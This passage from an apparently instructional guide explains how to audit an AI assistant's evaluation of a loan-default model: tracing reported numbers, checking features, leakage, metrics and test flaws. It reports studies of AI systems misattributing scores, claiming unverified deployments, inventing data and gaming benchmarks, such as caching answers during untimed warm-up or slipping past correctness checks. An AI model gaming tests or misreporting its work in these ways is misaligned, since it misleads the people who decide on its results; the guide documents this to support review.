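
| Reported number | Result file and entry | Model | Data | Script |
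|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.0% | eval_incumbent.json, accuracy 0.9400 | Incumbent | 10,000 test loans | evaluate.py, line 62 |
| 97.3% | eval_candidate.json, accuracy 0.9730 | Candidate | 10,000 test loans | evaluate.py, line 62 |
| 0.880 | eval_incumbent.json, AUC 0.8801 | Incumbent | 10,000 test loans | evaluate.py, line 71 |
| 0.887 | eval_candidate.json, AUC 0.8871 | Candidate | 10,000 test loans | evaluate.py, line 71 |

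If the value 0.880 also appeared in the log of a discarded candidate, the reviewer might have found that log first when searching for the number. If it appeared only in that log, the number in the scorecard would be misattributed.

The model column should include both the model's name and its file's fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. In one software project that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version. A lender can make the same mistake by testing one saved model and deploying another. Comparing the two fingerprints shows in seconds whether the files are the same.

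### Rerunning one number

A result file shows only that some program wrote a value, so the reviewer, or a colleague who can run the code, should reproduce at least one decisive number. The easiest way is to recalculate the metric from the saved predictions. For example, an accuracy of 97.3% on 10,000 loans means 9,730 correct predictions, which anyone can count in a spreadsheet. Loading the saved model and scoring the test loans again takes more work, but it also confirms that the predictions came from that model. Training the model again from the raw data with the recorded seed takes the most work.

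In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on papers by five AI research systems. They reran each submitted solution and compared its score with the one in the paper. The scores matched in all 12 papers by their own system, in 11 and 9 of 12 for two others, and in 5 of 12 for each of the remaining two. In one mismatch, the paper reported 25.39 but the submitted solution scored 22.79. The higher number came from an ablation run, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. The language model writing the paper had received summaries from every stage of the work and used a score from the wrong one.

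Other mismatches had more ordinary causes. Some solutions crashed because helper files were missing, and some scores moved by 2% or 3% because nobody had fixed the random seed. One solution scored 26.26 with a particular computer setting on and 22.34 with it off. A mismatch like this last one can do harm even if nobody meant to mislead. If a loan model depended on such a setting and the live system lacked it, the lender would get the worse model.

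Because some scores vary between runs, Meng and colleagues ran each test five times and allowed a difference of 1% or three standard deviations (as a share of the average score), whichever was larger. A 1% tolerance is too loose for a lender to copy. One percent of an AUC of 0.887 is about 0.009, but the candidate leads the incumbent by only 0.007, so the check could accept the incumbent's score as the candidate's. A saved model scoring the same loans again should reproduce every digit in the report. Only retraining needs a tolerance, which has to be much smaller than the difference the decision depends on.

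### When the stated and the executed query differ

Rerunning the code will not reveal that it selected the wrong loans, because it will select the same loans again and return the same number. The reviewer therefore also has to compare the report's description of the data with the query the program ran.

In one experiment, Luo and colleagues made 30% of the labels in a test set wrong, so a valid method should score at most about 70%. One of the AI systems reported 71%. Its code showed that it had used only part of the dataset, but its paper did not mention this. The other system reported 97% in one run and 100% in another, and in both it had used part of the data or generated its own. Without the impossible scores, readers of the papers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

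An answer can be right even when the query behind it is wrong. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* reports a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote database queries for 100 questions under three prompts. It answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly. Of those correct answers, 11, 13 and 11 came with a query that failed a comparison with the reference query, for instance because a filter was missing or a join (the step that links two tables) was wrong. A query with a missing filter can still return the right answer if the table contains no rows that the filter would have removed, but it may return a wrong one after the next data update.

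These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected queries that were written differently but meant the same. The samples of correct answers are also tiny. When one prompt asked the model to describe the intended operations before writing the query, the final answer was consistent with both the description and the executed query in only 67 of 100 cases, although 83 of the queries ran. A model's description of its method is therefore weak evidence of what the program did.

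For the loan model, the reviewer should check which loans the executed query includes, which dates it covers, how it joins the tables, and what it counts as a default. If the report describes a test on completed loans but the query doesn't exclude loans still being repaid, the scorecard describes a different population from the report.

### When a mismatch should stop the review

Some mismatches need only a correction. The reviewer can list a rounding error, or a wrong figure in a footnote that nobody will use, for the assistant or its operator to fix. If a helper file is missing, the reviewer can ask for it and run the code again. A number that the assistant calculated in the prose, such as a difference between two scores, is acceptable if the reviewer can trace both scores and repeat the calculation.

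The review should stop when a number that affects the promotion decision belongs to another model, dataset or run, when no run produced it, or when the executed query selects different loans from those in the report. It should also stop if the lender cannot supply the records for such a number. The number may still be correct, but the lender should not promote a model based on a headline number it has no evidence for.

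A reviewer who has stopped at one misattributed number should expect others and trace the whole scorecard again, rather than replace only that number. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, four of the seven failures in one system came from using scores from the wrong stage. A better repair is to have a script insert the values directly from the result files, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect would remove most of the misattribution they found. Somebody still has to check that the script reads the right files.

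In the loan example, all four numbers match their runs and the query selects the loans the report describes. The reviewer can go on to the two features the assistant named.

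## Checking that the features and data are real

The loan report names "employment_stability_index" and "collection_calls_90d" as the candidate's top features. A claim like this can go wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different check:

| Fault | Invented loan example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is in no table | A "spending discipline score" that the lender has never kept | Compare the name with the schema, the database's own list of tables and columns |
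| The column exists but means something else | Monthly income that the report treats as yearly | Read the data dictionary, which defines each column |
| The value arrives after the prediction | The loan's final balance, in a model that judges applications | Compare the time of recording with the moment of prediction |
| Nobody measured the feature's influence | "Income drives the improvement", with no test behind it | Refit the model without the feature and compare |

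A real and well-understood feature can still be built from damaged data, so the reviewer also counts rows and compares a sample of values with their source.

### Names that match nothing

Language models readily invent column names when they can't see the real ones. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 500 questions about an eight-table business database without showing it the schema. The database rejected 97.6% of the resulting queries, mainly because they named columns that did not exist. The researchers then added software that supplied the current schema and checked column names before running each query. After that, 2.6% of the queries still failed and 62.6% of the answers were right, so about a third of the queries ran normally but returned a wrong answer.

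Newer models seldom write queries that fail to run. In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), Claude 5 and GPT 6 made syntax errors in 2.6% and 1.0% of their queries. But 20.6% and 14.2% of the queries included a dimension (a column such as region or age group) that did not belong, and 19.0% and 17.7% left out one that was needed.

An agent that runs its own queries gets an error message when it names a column that doesn't exist, and it can then try again. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) found that this self-correction removed all but one of the undefined-column errors in one set of tests. Self-correction did not fix errors of meaning, such as confusing two columns with similar names.

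A reviewer who finds one invented name has reason to check all the others. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (Moore, Verma and Dutt, 2026), five older models wrote series of increasingly complex queries. A model that contradicted the database schema in an early query often did so again in the final one. These repeats were generally more common when the model could see its earlier queries.

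The assistant may have built a feature from several columns, so a name missing from the schema doesn't prove that the feature was invented. The reviewer should also search the code for a line that creates it and check the list of inputs stored with the saved model. At the lender, "employment_stability_index" isn't in any table, no line of code creates it, and the saved model doesn't take it as an input. The metrics are unaffected, since the model never used the feature. But the assistant evidently didn't get its list of top features from the model, so the reviewer has no reason to believe the rest of the list.

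### Real columns with the wrong meaning

A schema shows that a column exists and whether it holds text or numbers, but it usually gives little information about what the values mean. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same 99 questions about a retail database with 25 tables. The models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly with only the schema, and between 67.7% and 68.7% with a short document that explained the measures and conventions.

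Many of the errors look harmless in code. One table recorded the stock of each product in each shop every day, and the models often added up all the days, which gave about 1,000 times the true stock. A promotion code of 1 meant "no discount", so a query about discounts had to leave those rows out. Questions about the last quarter returned nothing, because the models counted back from today's date and the data ended in 2009.

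Both researchers work at Cube, which sells software for defining business data, and they deliberately included questions that depended on such conventions. The models also had only one attempt at each query and couldn't look at the data first. An agent that can explore the tables would probably notice some of these problems, so the gap may well be smaller in practice. Still, all three models got nearly a third of the answers wrong even when they were given the document.

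The lender should give the assistant its data dictionary before the work starts, and the reviewer should read the definition of every feature from which the report draws a conclusion. It also helps to look at each feature's lowest, highest and most common values. For example, a column called "months_since_default" might hold 999 for borrowers who have never defaulted. The reviewer couldn't tell this from the name, and the column's average would be meaningless.

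### Rows that multiply or disappear

Even a correctly chosen column can end up attached to the wrong loans. *Fail Loudly* gives two examples of errors in combining tables. In one, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side but didn't specify how to match the rows, so the program paired every row in one table with every row in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In the other, an agent used an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both tables, and one year silently dropped out of the analysis.

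Row counts would have exposed the first error immediately. An inner join may shorten a table for good reasons, so to catch the second error the reviewer also has to check which rows are missing. It is sensible to record the number of rows before and after every join and filter, and to count the distinct loans each time as well, because duplicated and lost rows can cancel out in the total.

*Fail Loudly* also introduces RADAR, software that sits between an agent and its data, records each step and blocks some faulty ones before they run. It rejects column names that are neither in the input tables nor defined in the query. If a query combines two tables that each have several rows without a condition for pairing those rows, RADAR blocks it until the agent adds one or states that it wants every combination. In the ranking example, this led the agent to pair the entries by rank.

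RADAR is more cautious about filter values. Suppose a query selects rows where the country is "United States", but the agent has seen only "USA" and "Canada" in that column. If the agent has seen only a preview, "United States" may appear further down. RADAR therefore rejects the value only when it has the complete list. A list is complete if it has no repeats and its length matches the database's count of distinct values. RADAR skips this check for columns with too many values to list. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR reports what it found in the relevant columns and leaves the decision to the agent, because an empty result can be correct.

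The researchers compared RADAR with DS-STAR, the agent whose 405 normal-looking wrong answers came up earlier, on the same 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. Both systems used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Outcome | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking wrong answers | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Wrong transformation, such as a bad join (share of delivered results) | 12.4% | 3.7% |
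| Wrong scope or selection (share of delivered results) | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Errors fell, but many remain. Transformation errors dropped by more than two-thirds, as one would expect from checks on joins and row counts. Wrong scope was still the most common error, probably because RADAR compares a query with the data and not with what the person asking meant.

As a count of wrong answers, 289 is probably also too low, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero, and two of the benchmarks gave partial credit. When the researchers switched off RADAR's checks, repairs and feedback, silent errors rose to 377. When they left these on but gave the agent only basic information about the files at the start, errors rose to 409. So the checks seem to help little if the agent starts without a proper look at the data.

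A reviewer can make the same checks by hand. The lender's table of collection calls has one row per call, so joining it directly to the loans would repeat a loan for every call. An inner join would also drop every borrower the lender hadn't called, and most of those borrowers repaid. The log shows 10,000 different loans and 300 defaults before and after the join, so the assistant avoided both mistakes.

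### Values that nobody recorded

When an AI assistant has to extract data from a document, it may invent values. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, used AI agents to build test cases for a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. For one test they needed measurements from a published graph, so they asked an agent running on ChatGPT 5.4 to read off the points. The agent captured some complex trends, but it ignored some data points, made others up, and expressed no doubt about the result. The researchers had to digitise the graph by hand.

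The simulation was going to be judged against those measurements. If the invented points had stayed in, somebody could have adjusted the simulation to match them and taken the match as evidence that it worked.

An assistant can also copy a gap in its source. In the team's other test case, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 left a term out of an equation where the original publication was ambiguous, and the simulation then overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. People found the error by reviewing and testing the model, after automated checks alone had missed it. An incomplete data dictionary could mislead a lender's assistant in the same way.

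These are single incidents, so they don't establish an error rate. But a lender whose assistant reads incomes from scanned payslips, for example, should have someone compare a random sample with the originals. If 5% of the values are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong value. The loan model's data came straight from the lender's database, so the reviewer can skip this step.

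### Information that arrives too late

According to the data dictionary, "collection_calls_90d" counts the calls that the collections team made to a borrower about the loan over 90 days. The team starts calling only after a missed payment. Applicants haven't missed a payment on the loan they are applying for, so their value is always zero. In the table of past loans, though, the column includes many calls, because those loans have ended.

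This is a form of *leakage*, which includes using test data in training or any other information that would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. People make the same mistake. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers in 30 fields with leakage errors. Some assistants may have learned it from human code. *SemPipes* (2026) briefly examined pipelines from two AI systems and found that both tended to reproduce leakage from code on the contest site Kaggle.

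*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily agents use information from after the time of prediction when they choose the inputs for a medical model. The model predicted which patients would die in hospital, and the artificial records included length of stay, procedures and complications that arose after admission. When the instructions asked for the highest AUC and did not mention the time of prediction, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose at least one of these later columns in all ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither did so in any of ten runs. A test of Claude Fable 5.1 found no leakage under either instruction.

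Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped the leaks in all ten runs, so the lender should state the moment of prediction in its instructions and the reviewer should check that it did. But ten clean runs don't rule out an occasional leak. Older models followed the instruction less reliably. DeepSeek V3 still leaked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, though the full records of those runs no longer exist. A simple program that keeps adding whichever feature raises the score most also chose the late columns, so language models are not the root of the problem.

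To find leakage, the reviewer compares the time at which each value became available with the moment of prediction. Bao and colleagues write this as a rule:

A_j = 1 if t_j ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise

Here t_j is when the value of feature j becomes available, and t_pred is when the model has to predict. A feature built from several columns gets the lowest A among them, so a single late column rules out the whole feature. The checker also rejects any built feature whose source columns the agent has not declared.

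Looking for suspicious names works much less well. When the researchers renamed length of stay "severity_index" and similarly disguised the other late columns, a list of forbidden names went from catching the leak in all ten runs to catching it in none. The check on source columns still caught it every time, but it relies on what the agent declares, so a false declaration would get through. The reviewer should therefore read the code that builds each important feature, especially since Luo and colleagues' checker detected leakage much better with the logs and code than with the paper alone.

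The date also has to be when somebody recorded the value, which may differ from the date the value describes. A column called "income" could hold the figure from the application or one that staff updated a year later.

Leakage can also come from the way the assistant prepared the test, even if every column is legitimate. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons in which the only difference was one such mistake:

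| Mistake | Average rise in AUC, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replacing a category, such as a postcode, with its average outcome, test rows included | 2.42 |
| Choosing features with the test outcomes in view | 1.93 |
| Leaving copies of test rows in the training data | 1.52 |
| Rescaling numbers or filling gaps with test rows included | About zero |

The lender's candidate leads the incumbent by 0.7 points of AUC, so a typical case of any of the three larger mistakes could account for the whole lead. But the effects behind these averages varied widely, and Sharma used small datasets of 150 to 6,366 rows with deliberately planted faults. Using average outcomes, for instance, added nearly ten points on one dataset and almost nothing on another. In a further test, this mistake added 5.87 points when each category had about two rows and 0.61 when each had fifty. A reviewer should therefore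 worry more about postcodes with a handful of loans each than about large regions.

Some agent systems look for these mistakes themselves. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes an agent that passes its data preparation code through a leakage checker before running each script and rewrites the code if the checker finds a problem. At the lender, the reviewer finds no such mistakes in the preparation code, and "collection_calls_90d" is the only late column among the model's inputs.

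### Influence that nobody measured

When a report calls a feature important, a calculation should support the claim. If the output files contain none, the reviewer can ask for a refit, which means training the model again without the feature but with the same data, settings and random seed, then testing it on the same loans. The drop in performance shows how much the feature added.

The choice of metric affects how large the drop looks. In real records of 430,731 hospital admissions, Bao and colleagues found that late columns raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC by 0.38. AUPRC depends more on how well a model picks out rare cases. Someone who looked only at AUC might conclude that the late columns hardly mattered, but even a gain of 0.07 would be ten times the candidate's lead at the lender.

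A small drop can also mislead if another column carries the same information. If the model had also used late fees, for example, it could have relied on those once the calls were removed, and the refit would have shown little change. The reviewer should therefore remove all late columns together. Similarly, the original model may rely heavily on a legitimate feature even if removing it causes only a small drop, because other features may replace it in the refit.

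The lender's reviewer asks for a refit without "collection_calls_90d". The original candidate caught 90 of the 300 defaults and raised 60 false alarms (flagged loans that were repaid). With the threshold set so that the refitted model also raises 60 false alarms, it catches 66 defaults. Accuracy falls only from 97.3% to 97.1%, even though the model catches over a quarter fewer defaults. The original candidate would probably catch fewer than 66 in use, because its estimates depend on a column that is zero for every applicant.

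## Checking what the metrics measure

The candidate has a late column among its inputs, which is reason enough not to promote it as it stands. But the assistant will probably report the same two metrics, accuracy and AUC, for the refitted model, so the reviewer still has to work out what they measure for this lender. The figures in this section are for the candidate as first reported, with "collection_calls_90d" included.

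### Four counts and six metrics

At a given decision threshold, every test loan falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are defaults that the model flagged, and false negatives (FN) are defaults that it missed. False positives (FP), or false alarms, are flagged loans that the borrower repaid, and true negatives (TN) are repaid loans that the model did not flag. The assistant's scorecard left these counts out, but the reviewer can get them from the saved predictions:

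| | Incumbent | Candidate | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults caught (TP) | 150 | 90 | 0 |
| Defaults missed (FN) | 150 | 210 | 300 |
| False alarms (FP) | 450 | 60 | 0 |
| Repaid loans not flagged (TN) | 9,250 | 9,640 | 9,700 |

Four common metrics are fractions of these counts:

| Metric | Formula | Question it answers | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all loans | What share of predictions were right? | 94.0% | 97.3% |
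| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of defaults did the model catch? | 50% | 30% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of flagged loans defaulted? | 25% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of repaid loans did the model flag? | 4.6% | 0.6% |

AUC needs no threshold, because it measures only how well the model ranks loans. Pick one defaulted loan and one repaid loan at random, and AUC is the chance that the defaulted one has the higher score:

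AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) / (defaults × repaid loans)

Random guessing scores about 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The test set has 300 × 9,700 = 2.91 million pairs, so the candidate's lead of 0.007 means it ranks about 20,000 more pairs correctly.

Calibration concerns whether the probabilities themselves are right. In a calibrated model, about 10% of the loans with a predicted risk of 10% default, and so on for every other value:

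P(default | predicted risk = p) = p

The simplest check is to divide the observed number of defaults by the expected number, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk. A more detailed check is to sort the loans into groups by predicted risk and compare the predicted and actual default rates in each group.

A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at very high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. The lender's scorecard has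 no calibration results, so the reviewer should ask for them.

### When the outcome is rare

Of the test loans, 3% defaulted, so a program that predicts "no default" for every loan has an accuracy of 97.0%. The candidate's accuracy is 97.3%, or 30 more correct predictions per 10,000 loans. The incumbent's accuracy is 94.0%, lower than always predicting "no default", even though the incumbent catches half of the defaults.

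The assistant's choice of accuracy is unsurprising because the metric is common in published research. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no predictions reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, AUC was the most common metric.

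The false-alarm rate can also look reassuring when the outcome is rare. The incumbent wrongly flags only 4.6% of repaid loans, but there are so many repaid loans that three-quarters of its flags are false alarms. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives a more extreme example of screening for type 1 diabetes, which about 0.55% of people have. Even if the test is right for 95% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it, only about one positive result in ten is correct. Some people use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of flags that were wrong, which would be 75% for the incumbent, so it helps to check whether the report divided by the number of repaid loans or the number of flags.

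Researchers disagree about whether AUC is misleading when the outcome is rare. Critics say it hides how hard it is to get good precision and good recall together, and many of them prefer AUPRC, the metric that rose sharply when Bao and colleagues added late columns. Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUC properly measures ranking, whereas AUPRC changes with how common the outcome is and ignores true negatives. Their argument is about medicine, but true negatives also matter to a lender because they are the good customers it lends to. Both sides accept that AUC alone cannot show whether a model is worth using.

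### What the errors cost

Suppose the lender estimates that a missed default costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $200 in staff time and lost business. The errors then cost:

- Incumbent: 150 × $5,000 + 450 × $200 = $840,000
- Candidate: 210 × $5,000 + 60 × $200 = $1,062,000

The candidate makes fewer than half as many errors, but its errors cost $222,000 more in total because it makes 390 fewer cheap errors but 60 additional expensive ones. Flores and colleagues show that ranking models by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by total cost only if both kinds of error cost the same. In this example, an expensive error costs 25 times as much as a cheap one.

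The lender's estimates don't have to be precise. The candidate's errors cost more in total whenever a missed default costs more than 6.5 times as much as a false alarm (390 divided by 60), so the $5,000 estimate could be far too high without changing the result.

Combining precision and recall into an F1 score doesn't solve the problem. The candidate's F1 is 0.40 and the incumbent's is 0.33, so the model with the worse errors still scores higher. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by whether the correct probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves out the consequences of errors or accounts for them properly. F1 was the only one of the 32 to fail both standards. Accuracy failed the first at most thresholds. For example, when the researchers corrected the ADNEX model's probabilities, it caught more of the malignant tumours at the usual 10% threshold,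 but its accuracy fell because it also raised more false alarms.

Costs also determine the best threshold. Flagging an applicant with default risk p is worthwhile when p × $5,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $200, which is when p is above 200/5,200, or about 3.8%. This threshold is right only if the model is calibrated. If its predictions are half the true risk, a 3.8% threshold will flag only applicants whose true risk is above 7.7%.

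Medical researchers often use the same reasoning to calculate *net benefit*, where N is the number of cases and t is the threshold:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

For the lender, t/(1 − t) is 200/5,000, or 0.04. The incumbent's net benefit is 0.0132 and the candidate's is 0.0088. Multiplying each by 10,000 loans and $5,000 gives savings of $660,000 and $438,000 compared with flagging nobody. Flagging everybody would have a negative net benefit, since 9,700 false alarms cost more than 300 defaults.

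### Comparing models at equal numbers flagged

This doesn't prove that the candidate is the worse model, because it flags 150 loans while the incumbent flags 600, and almost any model will miss more defaults if it flags a quarter as many loans. The reviewer finds the reason for the gap in the evaluation script, which used the lender's current threshold for the incumbent and 0.5, a common software default, for the candidate. For a calibrated model, a threshold of 0.5 minimizes expected cost only when both kinds of error cost the same. The assistant's report doesn't mention the different thresholds, and a reviewer with only the report could easily miss them, just as Luo and colleagues' checker missed most metric misuse when it had only the paper.

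The reviewer should therefore ask for both models' results at the same number of flagged loans, K. A model that catches TP defaults then misses 300 − TP and raises K − TP false alarms, so the model that catches more defaults also has higher recall, precision and accuracy, and lower costs. The reviewer then doesn't need to choose among these metrics. The obvious starting value for K is 600, because the lender already handles that many flags. The promotion decision should wait for the result.

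AUC can't replace this comparison, even though it doesn't depend on a threshold. It reflects the ranking at every possible threshold, including ones no lender would use, and a small lead in AUC could come entirely from those. AUC can also, in effect, weight thresholds differently for each model. Flores and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for a calibrated model, AUC amounts to an average over thresholds weighted by the model's own scores.

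Flores and colleagues give an example in which the range of thresholds changes which model scores best. Doctors may recommend a preventive drug when a woman's risk of breast cancer is above a certain level, but guidelines disagree on whether that level should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The researchers compared four models by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for cancer, 0 for none). Lower is better. One model, tuned for a 2% threshold, had the worst score overall, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When the researchers counted only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. All four models were poor at ranking, with AUCs around 0.6, so the example gives doctors little help in choosing a model. It is still relevant to the lender, whose threshold of 3.8% is also far from the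 middle of the scale.

### When the average hides a group

All these metrics pool every borrower in the test. Suppose 100 of the 300 defaulters were self-employed. The incumbent could then have reached its 50% recall by catching only 30 of them (30%) and 120 of the other 200 (60%). This difference would be even harder to see in the accuracy figure, which depends mostly on repaid loans in both groups.

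Calibration errors can cancel out completely. In the segment Ahmadi Achachlouei describes, the model predicted 25 too few defaults. If it had predicted 25 too many among everyone else, the overall ratio of observed to expected defaults would have been exactly 1.

AUC can also hide poor performance within a group, though less obviously. If self-employed applicants default more often, a model that gives all of them higher scores will rank many pairs of applicants correctly, even if it can't tell which self-employed applicants are risky. Precision is naturally lower in groups where few people default, so a gap in precision between two groups doesn't by itself mean that the model works worse for one of them.

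The reviewer should ask for recall, false-alarm rate and calibration separately for each group that matters to the lender, along with the number of defaults in each. Van Calster and colleagues cite early recommendations of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome for judging a model's performance. By that standard, the lender has enough defaults overall but barely enough among the self-employed. In a group with 20 defaults, each default the model misses lowers recall by five percentage points.

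### Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the results

The candidate does better on accuracy, precision, false-alarm rate, AUC and F1, and worse on recall and cost. Anyone who chooses the main metric after seeing these results can choose which model wins, perhaps without meaning to. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing study protocols in advance to avoid what they call performance hacking. A lender can take a similar precaution by writing down its criteria before the assistant runs the final test.

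The *main metric* should follow from how the lender will use the scores. If the lender can act on any number of flags and knows what each kind of error costs, a good choice is the total cost of errors at the threshold it will use. If its staff can handle only 600 flagged applications, the metric should be the number of defaults caught among the 600 highest scores. People inside the organisation sometimes disagree about costs. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries considered thresholds anywhere from 5% to 40% reasonable. When this happens, the lender can agree on a plausible range and average over it, as Flores and colleagues did for breast cancer.

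The *smallest gain that matters* depends on the cost of switching. With the same number of flags, catching one more default also means one fewer false alarm, which saves $5,200. Suppose that replacing the model costs $50,000 in testing and integration, and that the lender expects to score 10,000 similar applications before the next replacement. Over those applications, the candidate has to catch at least ten more defaults than the incumbent to recoup the cost. AUC alone isn't enough for this calculation, because the same gain of 0.007 could save a lot of money or none, depending on which loans moved up the ranking.

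*Must-pass conditions* cover faults that a good result on the main metric should not outweigh. *Beyond AUC*, a review of prediction models in cancer care, argues that a model with a high AUC but poor calibration and no net benefit is not ready for use. The lender's conditions might be:

- Every input is available when the person applies.
- The errors cost less than flagging nobody and less than flagging everybody.
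- The ratio of observed to expected defaults is between 0.8 and 1.25, overall and in each large group.
- Recall in each large group is no more than five percentage points below the incumbent's at the same total number of flags.

The limits in the last two conditions are judgements, and another lender could reasonably set different ones.

Van Calster and colleagues object in general to requiring a minimum recall, because meeting the same minimum could require very different thresholds depending on the model and on how common the outcome is. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* describes a model with such a minimum, whose threshold the researchers set to identify at least 80% of the children at high risk. A lender that insisted on 80% recall might have to accept thousands of false alarms. If missed defaults are that serious, it makes more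 sense to assign them a higher cost.

The lender may still discover later that one of its criteria was a mistake. It can change the criterion, but it should record the reason and test the models again on loans that nobody has used yet.

### A correct average for a different question

Even a well-chosen metric can mislead if its name could mean two things. In September 2026, KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* described an experiment in which Nate Rosidi asked GPT-5.6 Terra for the average delivery time in a table of 40 orders. The model subtracted the shipping date from the delivery date and reported 2.6 days. Rosidi wanted to know how long customers waited after placing an order, which averaged 6.09 days.

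The subtraction itself was correct. Rosidi then gave the answer to a new session and asked it to verify every number for an executive presentation. The second session corrected a row count and confirmed the 2.6-day figure.

"Delivery time" could mean either measure, and a warehouse manager would probably want the 2.6. Even 6.09 probably underestimates how long customers wait, because the average leaves out the 18 of the 40 orders that had not arrived. A lender has the same problem with recent loans, which have had less time to default.

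OpenAI advises ChatGPT users to define metrics clearly at the start and confirm them with the model. For the loan report, that means stating what counts as a default (such as 90 days without a payment), the period covered, and the loans included. The reviewer can then compare the definition with the columns in the calculation, as Rosidi suggests doing to catch such errors.

### Scores gained through a flaw in the test

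A correctly defined metric can also measure the wrong thing if the model or agent finds a way to score well without doing the task. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI models 36 long tasks, such as making a program run faster. Each model tried every task three times, and the researchers examined its best solution to each, 252 in all. Sixteen of these (6.3%) exploited some peculiarity of the test, including eight from GPT-5.5. Only three of the 252 used a genuinely new method.

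Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into categories, and the researchers checked by hand only those it had labeled new, so the figure of 16 is less certain than the figure of three. The best of three attempts may also contain more shortcuts than a typical attempt, since a successful shortcut raises the score. This selection still matters to a lender, because an assistant that tries many models will also report the one that scored best.

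In a separate part of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up SHA-256, a standard way of computing a file's fingerprint. Its program calculated and stored the answer during the untimed warm-up, then returned it during the timed run. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster.

In the best-known case, a company published such results as a success. Sakana AI announced in February 2025 an AI system that writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Outsiders then failed to confirm the speed-ups, according to Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a revised version of its technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the company credits a Twitter user with helping to discover that the system had found a way to cheat. A memory flaw in the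 evaluation code had let some kernels avoid the check that their answers were correct. According to the report, this affected a small percentage of cases, and the company has since repaired the evaluation code.

The company had checked its best kernels before publication and still missed the problem. Later that year, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 tasks from the same public benchmark. Leaving out the tasks with flaws that a program could exploit reduced the average to 1.49 times. Some kernels had passed the benchmark's own checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The system was producing faster programs, but the headline average greatly overstated the improvement.

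The benchmark had tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. The researchers' replacement uses several configurations and starting conditions. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a related safeguard, scoring the agents' code on tasks the agents have never had access to. A lender can do this by keeping some past loans where the assistant can't read them and having a person run the final test.

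For a loan model, the flaw could be a script that skips every loan for which the model returns no score. A model that failed on the most difficult applications would then look better than one that scored them all. The reviewer should check how many loans went into each metric, read the evaluation script, and find out whether the assistant could change it. Unexpectedly large gains should be checked first, but a shortcut can also produce a believable gain. The lender's script scores all 10,000 loans for both models. Its only fault is that the two thresholds are unequal.

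## Testing whether the conclusion follows from the results

The loan report calls the candidate "clearly superior" to the incumbent. The four numbers behind that phrase are correct, but they may still support only a much weaker claim. A conclusion usually goes too far in one of five ways:

| How the conclusion goes too far | Question to ask | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The gain is within the normal variation between runs or samples | Would another run, or other loans, produce the same winner? | Repeated seeds, and a confidence interval from a paired comparison |
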